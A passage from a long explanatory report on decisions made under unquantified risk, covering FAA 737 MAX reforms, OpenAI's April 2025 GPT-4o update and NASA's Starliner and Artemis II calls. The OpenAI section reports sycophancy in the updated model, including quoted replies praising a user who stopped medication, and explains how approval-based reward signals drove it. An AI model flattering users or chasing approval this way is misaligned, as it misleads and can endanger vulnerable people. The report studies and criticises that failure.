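The inspector general published these findings in April 2023. According to CNN (2023), the watchdog concluded that the FAA's decision "aligned with its typical processes" but called those processes outdated and found that officials were not uniformly trained to use them. The main criticisms, reproduced by HSToday, were that the FAA had gone more than a decade without updating its order on assessing risk after accidents and that it lacked measurements of how pilots react to abnormal situations, which was the weakest part of the December analysis.

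The seven recommendations cover three areas:

- **Grounding decisions:** the FAA should document the process by which it makes key safety decisions, such as a possible grounding, when it sees a need for urgent action.
- **Risk assessment:** it should put current safety data into the TARAM handbook, including data from abroad. It should also check whether the numerical guidelines still suit its needs, reconcile the handbook with a separate safety manual, and train both the engineers who do the calculations and the managers who review them.
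- **Certification:** it should require safety assessments that look at a new aircraft's systems together, and apply the remaining lessons of the MAX.

The FAA agreed to all seven of the inspector general's recommendations and gave planned completion dates. Most of them would improve its numbers, and better numbers after the Lion Air crash might have led to an earlier grounding. Only the first deals directly with the events of March 2019, and it would have the FAA record how it makes decisions, not set a rule for handling unfinished estimates. The inspector general also listed the process's flexibility for engineers' judgement among the things that might weaken the FAA's response in future. The reformed process could therefore be less open than the old one to concerns that engineers can't quantify.

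After the crashes, Congress ordered a separate review of the FAA's risk assessment method, TARAM. A committee of outside experts carried it out for the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), though FAA managers declined to discuss the December analysis with the committee. According to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*, the review made thirteen recommendations, with deadlines of 6 to 18 months.

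The clearest sign of follow-up is a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which still has a placeholder for the date of issue. The draft shows that the FAA has been rewriting its method, but it does not show whether engineers are using the new version or whether the inspector general has closed any of the recommendations.

The FAA grounded a version of the MAX again in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 over Portland, Oregon. One Mile at a Time quotes the agency's head, Mike Whitaker, saying that it grounded the model "within hours". The 2019 grounding took three days, but the 2024 decision was easier because the aircraft had landed with a hole in its side and inspectors could check the rest of the fleet for the same defect. In 2019 the fault had to be inferred from satellite traces.

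A later case bears more directly on the risk assessments. After two bird strikes in 2023, a device that reduces vibration from unbalanced MAX engines activated and led to smoke inside the aircraft. Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 Max Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026) describes the inspector general's audit of the FAA's response, published on 21 April 2026. The auditors found that the FAA had largely followed its own policies, but that its review board had not fully resolved several concerns raised by accident investigators. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the investigators objected, among other things, that the risk assessment relied too heavily on human judgement and might not be conservative enough.

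## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

Unlike the FAA, which put off a decision in March 2019 because it had too little data, OpenAI had plenty of data when it decided in April 2025 whether to release an update to GPT-4o. Most of the data favoured a launch, and only the expert testers' impressions counted against it. OpenAI released the update, began to withdraw it three days later, and admitted within the week that launching had been "the wrong call".

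In a chatbot, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear even when it is false or bad for them. It can be as mild as a compliment, but a sycophantic chatbot may also agree with a user's mistake or encourage a dangerous plan because the user seems keen. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who jokingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". A more worrying reply, reported in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), went to a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. The model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

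### What could stop a launch

On 2 May 2025, a week after the release, OpenAI published a long explanation of the failure, which described the four kinds of check that every new version went through.

| Check | What it involved | Formal power to block a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Staff ran the model on stored sets of prompts, without any users, and scored its maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | No |
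| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced model designers talked to the model at length and judged whether it came across as helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models | No |
| Safety evaluations | Staff tested mainly whether a malicious user could get direct help in doing harm, and also how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
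| A/B test | A small number of users got the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used it | No |

Poor results in the other checks would presumably have made managers hesitate, but only the safety evaluations were "blocking". OpenAI also measured how often its models deceived users or made up facts, though mostly to track progress between versions.

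The tests that could block a launch were suited to catching deliberate misuse. Sycophancy harms ordinary users who like the answers they get, so a model could pass those tests and still praise someone for stopping their medication, as the April version evidently did.

OpenAI later described the final decision as whether to "withhold deploying this update" based only on the testers' impressions. The wording suggests that launching was the default once a version had passed its safety tests and done well with users, and that anyone with doubts had to give a reason to stop.

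### A reward for being liked

The flattery came from the way OpenAI had trained the update. Training starts with a model that can already write fluent text. Staff first adjust it with examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model changes so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals go into the score and how much each one counts.

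For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

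Suppose, for example, that a user asks about a bad business idea and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The older signals together favour the honest answer, but the thumbs signal favours the flattering one.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the older signals | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Score from the thumbs signal | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Combined score if thumbs count for 20% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
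| Combined score if thumbs count for 40% | 0.60 | 0.66 |

With these figures, the model learns to be honest if the thumbs signal counts for less than a third of the total, and to flatter if it counts for more. A small change in the weights near that threshold can therefore produce a large change in behaviour. Two small changes that look harmless separately may also cross the threshold together. OpenAI reported something similar. It had tried to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make the problem worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

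User approval already played a part in training before April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post published on 29 April, presents thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. A Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima in February 2026 describes an even larger source of user feedback, in which researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. The April update seems to have strengthened an existing influence, which would help explain why the previous version was sycophantic too.

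### A test with the same blind spot

In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of a product and compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old one. The method is standard in the software industry and works well when users' reactions are a fair proxy for what the company wants to know.

Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and picked the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it the next day. The return rate had become an important measure at OpenAI under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had the company start tracking usage closely in early 2023. Some colleagues questioned at the time why it mattered whether people used the product.

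The test was much weaker evidence than it looked, because training had pushed the model towards answers that users approve of, and the test then measured whether users approved. Suppose users liked 70 answers in 100 from the old version and 75 in 100 from the new one. The extra five could have come from better answers or from flattery, and the result would be the same either way.

The training signal and the test also captured reactions to a few answers over a short time. OpenAI admitted on 29 April that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user told that a foolish plan is brilliant may well give the answer a thumbs-up that afternoon and regret the plan a month later.

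Return visits were also a doubtful sign that users were better off. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 others for a month. People who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often.

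The people responsible for the update could have predicted without hindsight that approval would rise whether or not the answers improved, because they knew they had added a signal based on user approval. The offline evaluations avoided this weakness because they did not depend on users' ratings, but none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy.

### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
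|---|---|
| March | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders receive puzzling e-mails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has. Late in the month OpenAI releases an update known internally as GG |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release HH |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and Altman announces that it has "improved both intelligence and personality" |
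| 26–27 April | Users post examples of absurd flattery. By Sunday OpenAI accepts that something is wrong, and late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first explanation, which blames short-term feedback and does not mention the testers |
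| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer account and discloses that testers had doubts |

Within a weekend, the public found the problem that the A/B test had missed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Some were baiting the model, like the person quoted in the Wall Street Journal who asked if they were among the "smartest, kindest, most morally correct people ever to live". A single warm reply can seem merely polite, but hundreds of people comparing screenshots could see a pattern. The vibe checks came closer to this kind of scrutiny than the A/B test did, because the testers talked to the model at length and knew how earlier versions had behaved.

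### What the testers reported

Many people remember the episode as OpenAI ignoring experts who warned about sycophancy, and Cointelegraph (2025) described it that way in a headline. After the Times investigation, The Decoder, a news site about AI, went further, reporting that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone "warned against the release" because it found HH too sycophantic.

OpenAI's own account is milder. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while", and some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers had been told to focus on tone and style, but OpenAI's post does not mention this.

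The Times investigation, for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, falls between the two. A member of Model Behavior, the team that ran the vibe check, told them the team had said HH felt off. The article describes a model that tried too hard to prolong conversations and praised its users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss "this problem of sycophancy".

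The article gives no date for the channel. If it existed before the launch, the testers knew more than OpenAI's post suggests, though the post could still be literally true, because OpenAI claimed only that nobody had flagged sycophancy "as part of" the hands-on testing. A channel set up after the launch would not contradict OpenAI's account. OpenAI has an interest in the later date, while some of the employees spoke anonymously and may have wanted to distance themselves from the decision.

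Even the less favourable reading only partly supports the popular story. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reported that the testers had recommended against the launch. OpenAI also did not ignore them, since by its own account it considered holding the update back because of their impressions, then gave more weight to the positive signals from users. Unlike Boisjoly and his colleagues, the testers did not, as far as the record shows, oppose the launch or name the mechanism they feared.

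But "tone" and "sycophancy" may be closer than OpenAI implied. Excessive flattery is a fault of tone, and a designer who complains that a model has become gushing is describing sycophancy, even if the notes record it as a complaint about tone. One more question would have established what the testers disliked about the new style, but OpenAI did not say in its post whether anyone asked it.

### A number that could have existed

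Testing for sycophancy was possible in April 2025. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, had described in 2021 the danger of models that "single-mindedly pursue human approval". Anthropic, a rival company, developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022 and found that training on human feedback did not remove it and might encourage it. In 2023 Anthropic reported that the models that stand in for human judges during training sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anyone could download. OpenAI's own Model Spec told its models not to be sycophantic, and the company had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but it had not made any of that work part of its pre-launch review.

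A sycophancy test from 2022 or 2023 may not have caught the problem with this update. Early research mostly looked at whether a model repeated a user's opinions or went along with a factual mistake. A model could do reasonably well on those questions and still overpraise someone's idea for a café. OpenAI would probably have needed prompts closer to how people were using ChatGPT by April 2025, including the deeply personal requests for advice that it later admitted it had not treated as a primary focus.

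Still, staff could have made a crude comparison by giving HH and its predecessor the same fifty bad ideas and counting how many each one praised. Thiokol's engineers had needed laboratory equipment and months of work to measure how a cold O-ring behaves, and even then they could not say at what temperature it would fail. At OpenAI, an afternoon of typing might have turned a vague impression into a count, if someone had treated the impression as a reason to check.

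### Was the launch reasonable?

There are two serious arguments in OpenAI's defence. One is that a software release can be undone, unlike the Challenger launch. OpenAI restored the old version within about five days of starting the release. Altman made a general case for this approach at a TED conference in April 2025, where he described learning to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low" (quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* against OpenAI, 2026). After the rollback, OpenAI similarly wrote that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that tests miss.

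This is a good argument for a looser standard, but it has limits. OpenAI could restore the old model but not take back the advice the new one had given. The company said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on a harmful reply during those days, that would have been 5,000 people. Nobody knows the true figure, and it may have been far smaller.

The quick reversal also depended on the flattery being so crude that users noticed it and made jokes about it. A model that flattered more skilfully might draw no complaints and keep its high approval ratings. GG had been available since late March without a comparable outcry, though Altman acknowledged after the rollback that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Watching how users react after release is a reasonable way to catch glaring faults, but it is likely to miss faults that users enjoy.

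The other argument is that a comment as vague as "slightly off" gives managers and engineers little idea what to change or how serious the problem is. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and any new personality is likely to seem odd to someone. If testers had said much the same about updates that turned out well, the comment was almost no evidence of a problem. OpenAI's post does not include a count of earlier doubts, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers had noticed a real problem this time or are always uneasy about change.

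This defence wrongly treats launching and cancelling as the only choices. OpenAI could have asked the testers for their five worst transcripts, or run the A/B test for another two weeks and read some of the conversations. A delay would have done little harm, because the company considered the update too minor to announce in advance. Rodney Rocha's team had likewise asked only for pictures of Columbia's wing, not for the mission to end early. Even if a vague concern is a weak reason to abandon a launch, it can be a good reason to spend a day finding out what is behind it.

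OpenAI's decision was therefore less foolish than the popular account suggests, but it was still a mistake given what the company knew. Managers had a faint warning against the update and seemingly strong evidence for it. They gave that evidence too much weight, though they could have worked out its weakness from how the model was trained.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI went further in its post of 2 May than NASA or the FAA had gone in the reforms that followed their own failures. It undertook to treat faults of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It would do so on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good". That is a direct answer to a justification requirement, since it allows a concern to stop a release without a number behind it. OpenAI also promised to

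- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before every launch, weighing qualitative and quantitative evidence;
- give more weight to vibe checks and other interactive testing in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy to the review, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests generally;
- sometimes invite volunteers to try a model and comment on it before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

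OpenAI had already said in its 29 April post that it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and let users choose between several personalities.

Sycophancy tests let OpenAI measure a known fault in future models, but they don't detect faults that nobody has identified yet. If OpenAI's account is right, its testers faced a fault of that kind. Only the promise to let qualitative signals block a launch covers such cases, and it is also the hardest promise for outsiders to check.

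### Evidence that the promises were kept

OpenAI appears to have started measuring sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company mainly concluded from the episode that it urgently needed such tests, and that it sped up work already in progress. By February 2026 its models had sycophancy scores that could be compared, since Silberling (2026), in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model*, reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model.

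GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was also less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o in October and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found a significant improvement in conversations that simulated mental health crises. These findings are better evidence than a company's assurances because outsiders did the testing.

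There is much less evidence on whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. A company has little reason to announce that it held back an update because testers disliked it, and to outsiders the delay looks like an ordinary gap between releases. Georgetown Law's brief, written by four former US government technologists, could not establish in July 2025 whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions, because the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The brief also asked who had authorised the April release, how the update had scored on OpenAI's own measures and what score it would have needed.

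OpenAI remained under commercial pressure. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the figures in favour of HH had also included return visits. The target doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it means that a tester with a vague doubt about a popular new version would again be arguing against a number that the company badly wanted to increase.

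### The rest of GPT-4o's life

The rollback did not end the problem, because GG was also sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI did not go back further because the March update had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. OpenAI gave these measurable gains more weight than sycophancy, even though sycophancy was by then no longer a vague concern.

The April update is the best-documented decision in the history of GPT-4o, but it was probably not the most harmful. The worst harms that journalists have documented extend beyond the few days when HH was in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases, spread across the spring and summer of 2025, of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI, died before HH came out.

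OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it, but brought it back for paying subscribers after an outcry. In October Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want". OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said publicly that daily use had fallen to 0.1 per cent of users. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

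More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the model's retirement, and some credited it with keeping them alive. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said it had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April. These accounts suggest that user approval was partly a valid signal. Many people had good reasons to like GPT-4o, but the same warmth encouraged others in their delusions. An average rating cannot distinguish between the two groups, and a tester's sense that the model is too warm cannot do so on its own.

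### What the lawsuits may reveal

Court cases may eventually provide the most detailed evidence about the April decision. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits in California alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). A San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026); the Wall Street Journal counted thirteen.

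The allegation about internal warnings appears to concern the original release of GPT-4o in May 2024, so it does not confirm the popular story about the April 2025 update. Florida's attorney general, who sued on 1 June 2026, similarly alleges that OpenAI brought the 2024 launch forward to beat Google and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, this would be a clear case of experts asking for a delay and being overruled, but a separate case from the April update. To show that the model was sycophantic, Florida quotes OpenAI's admission of 29 April 2025.

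In June 2026, a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on user retention and sycophancy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

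The allegation of deliberate design is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which changes that looked promising separately accidentally combined badly. Internal messages could help settle that dispute. They could also show when the Slack channel was created, and so whether the testers had named the problem before HH was released.

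## Boeing's Starliner return, 2024

In August 2024, NASA decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the International Space Station without the two astronauts who had flown up in it, because engineers could not estimate how likely its thrusters were to fail on the way home. Boeing was confident that the crew could return in it. NASA acted on a risk it could not quantify, whereas OpenAI, eight months later, let favourable figures outweigh its testers' vague doubts.

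NASA wanted two different spacecraft to take astronauts to the station, in case one could not fly. In 2014 it gave Boeing a contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020. Starliner had flown twice without a crew, in 2019 and 2022, and thrusters had failed both times. On 5 June 2024 it took off with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on a test flight planned to last eight to 14 days.

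### Five thrusters and a Teflon part

Starliner has a capsule, which carries the crew and lands, and a service module behind it with small thrusters that turn the craft and move it in any direction. As Starliner approached the station, its software detected faults in five of these thrusters and shut them off. The craft could no longer move forward, and the crew had only weak control over where its nose pointed. Wilmore and Williams flew by hand within 250 metres of the station while the thrusters went through a planned series of test firings. Four of the five recovered, and Starliner docked.

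The service module was also leaking helium, the gas that pushes propellant to the thrusters. NASA and Boeing knew of leaks before the launch, and by the end of the mission seven of the eight helium manifolds had leaked. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) gives the probable cause as seals made of a material that the propellant's oxidiser attacks and O-rings that fitted their grooves badly. But the argument over the crew's return was mainly about the thrusters.

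Over the summer, engineers fired the thrusters in orbit and tested others on the ground at White Sands in New Mexico. They found that a Teflon part inside the thruster heated up, swelled and blocked the flow of propellant. But they could not tell how much a thruster could fire before its performance dropped. This uncertainty mattered most for the deorbit burn, when larger engines slow the craft so that it falls out of orbit, while the small thrusters keep it pointing the right way. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, said "we just don't know how much we can use the thrusters", according to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024).

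Thiokol's engineers had been in much the same position with cold O-rings before Challenger.

Further tests would not have settled the matter in time. NASA later appointed investigators, who listed probable causes besides the Teflon, including oxidiser that had partly vaporised and the pattern in which the guidance system fired the thrusters. The root cause was still unknown in February 2026, according to Aerospace America, so if NASA had insisted on a final number in August 2024, it would still have been waiting 18 months later.

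### Boeing's confidence

Boeing's executives stopped appearing at NASA's briefings in late July. On 2 August the company said on its website that it was confident in the spacecraft, and it posted nothing more there until the day Starliner returned.

Considerable evidence supported a crewed return. Most of the failed thrusters had recovered, and tests had produced a plausible explanation: overheating had made a part swell. Preventing overheating should therefore prevent the swelling. Steve Stich, manager of NASA's Commercial Crew Program, said in early September that the thrusters worked well as long as they were not fired in a way that overheated them.

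That remedy depended on knowing how much firing was too much, and nobody knew that. Boeing also had a lot to lose. It had already written off $1.6 billion on Starliner, and NASA had not yet certified the craft for regular flights. Some people the investigators interviewed thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program presented the data too optimistically, and a few considered it lobbying. These are reasons to check Boeing's analysis carefully, but they don't show that it was wrong.

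### A seat on another spacecraft

NASA announced its decision on 24 August, and officials said it was unanimous. The clearest statement of the reasoning is in the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Congress set up the panel in 1968 to advise NASA on safety, and its members followed the Starliner decision closely. They wrote that the thruster risk had remained "uncomfortably high due to inability to quantify the risk" of further failures. The lack of a figure counted against bringing the crew home in Starliner, whereas on the Challenger call it had counted against the engineers who wanted to wait.

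NASA could return Starliner without its crew because a SpaceX Dragon could bring them home. The panel called this a "critical advantage". The station had room for two extra people, and its managers had already stored SpaceX spacesuits there for emergencies. Less than a month before the next Dragon launch, NASA took two astronauts, Zena Cardman and Stephanie Wilson, off the flight to leave seats for Wilmore and Williams. The parts of the test that needed a crew had ended with the docking, so having the astronauts aboard for the return would have added little. The decision extended Wilmore and Williams's stay to nine months, until they landed in March 2025, and was a setback for Boeing.

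An alternative also makes the decision easier, because NASA no longer has to know how dangerous Starliner is, and engineers can often rank risks they cannot measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a return on Dragon would kill the crew once in 500 flights, and that engineers could say only that Starliner's risk was between one in 500 and one in 20. If Starliner were the only way home, that range would give NASA little help. With Dragon available, the range is enough to choose Dragon, since Starliner is no safer at any point in it and may be far more dangerous.

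The ranking depends on having a good alternative. Dragon had its own problems in 2024, including a main parachute that opened late, but it had flown eight crew rotation missions and four private flights. If no Dragon had been available, NASA would have had to choose between Starliner and leaving two people in orbit with no ride home. It might well have chosen Starliner despite the same doubts and evidence.

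An alternative is also useless if managers don't look for it, and Columbia's managers never looked for one. Early in the Starliner mission, the safety panel wondered whether NASA would seriously consider the Dragon.

### An empty landing

Starliner undocked on 6 September and landed at White Sands a minute after midnight, Eastern time. Two of the service module's thrusters ran hotter than expected during the deorbit burn but kept working. Then one of the capsule's own 12 thrusters failed. These have a different design from the service module's thrusters.

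Officials said that night that a spare thruster had taken over with no loss of performance. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, the failure left one working thruster for that direction of movement, and losing it "would have resulted in a loss of crew". The two statements are compatible, but only the second shows how little margin was left. The leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid that corroded the thruster.

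The safety panel took the capsule thruster's failure as "confirming the wisdom of the decision" to return Starliner without its crew, but it does so only in part. NASA had made that decision because of the service module's thrusters, which lasted through the burn. The failure is better evidence for the broader doubt that NASA and Boeing understood the propulsion system as well as they believed. Another sign of this, which the panel had noticed, was that someone had waived the rule on how many failures the capsule's thrusters must be able to survive, apparently without the flight or test data to justify it. But the decision would have been just as sound if every thruster had worked, and judging it by the result is outcome bias.

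Wilmore and Williams would have come home safely on Starliner, as people who had favoured a crewed return could point out, and Stich admitted that it was hard to sit through a successful landing without them. But one landing is weak evidence about the size of a risk. Suppose someone thought the chance of losing the crew was equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 50. A safe landing would be 99.9 per cent likely in the first case and 98 per cent likely in the second, so watching Starliner land should lower that person's probability for the higher risk only from 50 per cent to 49.5 per cent.

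The empty return flight also differed somewhat from one with a crew. NASA had simplified the departure so that the craft would move away from the station quickly, and had disabled the software that shuts off thrusters it flags as faulty.

### Pushing a rock uphill

In 2024, NASA officials described the debate as orderly. Ten days before the decision, Russ DeLoach, the agency's safety chief, said he was focused on "combating organizational silence" and that hearing everyone meant going slowly. When reporters raised rumours of formal dissents, officials replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from. After the decision, Stich said there had been some tension but it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

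In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate the flight. The team interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers, and NASA released its 312-page report on 19 February 2026. Many of the technical pages are blacked out, but the chapters on how people behaved are mostly intact. Roberto (2026), who had earlier studied the Columbia accident, reproduces a long passage from those chapters in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*.

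According to that passage, leaders at Boeing and in the Commercial Crew Program consistently signalled that they accepted the risk and were ready to undock. Many people found this premature. NASA staff outside the programme, including the technical authorities, a role NASA created after the Columbia accident, felt the programme undervalued or ignored their input. "Why bother?" one interviewee remembered people saying. "He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Another compared opposing the leaders to "pushing a rock uphill".

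Some interviewees traced the attitude to the space shuttle. Three of the managers had a background in shuttle operations, where a crew in trouble usually had no other way home. The interviewees suspected that these managers saw accepting some risk and flying the crew back on Starliner as "the only real path forward". If so, the managers were relying on an assumption that had been reasonable for the shuttle but no longer was. This would also explain why the safety panel worried whether NASA would consider the Dragon.

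The wish to preserve the Starliner programme added to this pressure. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), a letter to staff, NASA's new Administrator wrote that the goal of having two crew vehicles had influenced discussions of risk, and that people had argued for the programme's survival while the crew was still in orbit.

The investigators' findings contradict the earlier accounts on several points.

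| | Accounts from 2024 and January 2025 | What investigators heard |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of the meetings | Stich: tense, but technical | Yelling; "the ugliest environment that I've been in" |
| Technical authorities | The safety panel: they had an appropriate voice | They felt that managers undervalued or ignored them |
| Senior leaders | The safety panel: closely engaged throughout | They should have stepped in earlier |
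| Burden of proof | The safety panel: NASA demanded proof that the return was safe | Some felt that NASA had to show it was unsafe |

Timing probably explains part of the contradiction. Investigators quoted by the journalist Joey Roulette placed the worst meetings "early in the mission". They also found that the discussions improved after Boeing changed some of its team and senior leaders recognised that they should have been more active. The safety panel sat in on formal reviews, where the question may well have been whether Starliner was safe. The people who felt they had to prove it was unsafe may have been thinking of other, less formal meetings.

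Stich's denial is harder to reconcile with the interviews, even if he was thinking only of the last meetings. He ran the programme whose leaders the interviewees criticised, so he had a reason to play down the conflict. The interviewees were anonymous and looking back on a flight that everyone by then regarded as a failure, which may have made their memories harsher. Still, several raised the behaviour without being asked. The conflict they described is compatible with unanimity at the end, when the supporters of a crewed return were the ones who had to give way.

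The doubts needed more than receptive managers to prevail. The investigators found that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. The panel had seen something similar in 2024, when a Boeing-directed meeting assessed the data and a NASA board then asked for more analysis. Wilmore and Williams were also pressing for data and testing from the station, according to Isaacman. Even with a Dragon available, the support of two astronauts, an independent panel watching and the memory of two lost shuttles, the doubters struggled for most of the summer.

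### The doubts that lost in June

Similar doubts before the launch had not stopped it. Tests before the first flight in 2019 had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than the limits Boeing had qualified them for. Thrusters then failed on both uncrewed flights. The investigations of those failures often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted the problem as unexplained, and NASA agreed to fly a crew before the heating question was resolved. The investigators concluded that this mischaracterised how serious the thermal risk was.

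The alternative to launching was another delay, in a programme that had already scheduled more than 30 launch attempts for this flight. Over the five years before the launch, the team had spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. Witnesses said they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. So the thruster doubts did not stop the launch, when acting on them meant one more delay, but they did change the plan for the crew's return, when a Dragon was flying anyway.

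### A mishap nobody declared

NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only when it released the report. A mishap is Type A if it costs at least $2 million, destroys a crewed craft or involves an unexpected loss of controlled flight. Starliner had lost control on its way to the station, and Isaacman put the cost at a hundred times the threshold. He wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision not to declare a mishap at the time.

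The lack of a prompt declaration hurt the doubters in particular. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said in December 2025 that one would have "dramatically improved" communication about who had the authority to decide and how the crew question would be resolved. The panel, whose report on 2024 had been full of praise, later recommended that NASA require timely declarations, as NASA reported in February 2026. Such a rule suits concerns that nobody can quantify, because engineers would only need to report that five thrusters had failed on the way up, without estimating the chance of a failure on the way home.

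NASA has also changed what Boeing must prove. It will not put another crew on Starliner until engineers understand and correct the technical causes and the propulsion system is fully qualified. Boeing says it has made substantial progress. In June 2026 the next flight, a cargo-only mission, still had no date and could have been up to a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). NASA can wait because Dragon is still taking its crews to the station.

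## The Artemis II heat shield, 2026

In April 2026 NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon with a type of heat shield that had lost chunks of material on its only earlier flight. Several experts had urged the agency not to put a crew on board. NASA relied instead on nearly two years of tests and modelling, and the crew splashed down safely on 10 April. Of the seven decisions, this is the only one in which formal analysis outweighed experts' doubts and the flight went well. Unlike Starliner's astronauts, who came home in a Dragon, the Artemis II crew could return only in their own capsule, Orion, once they had left Earth.

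### Gas with nowhere to go

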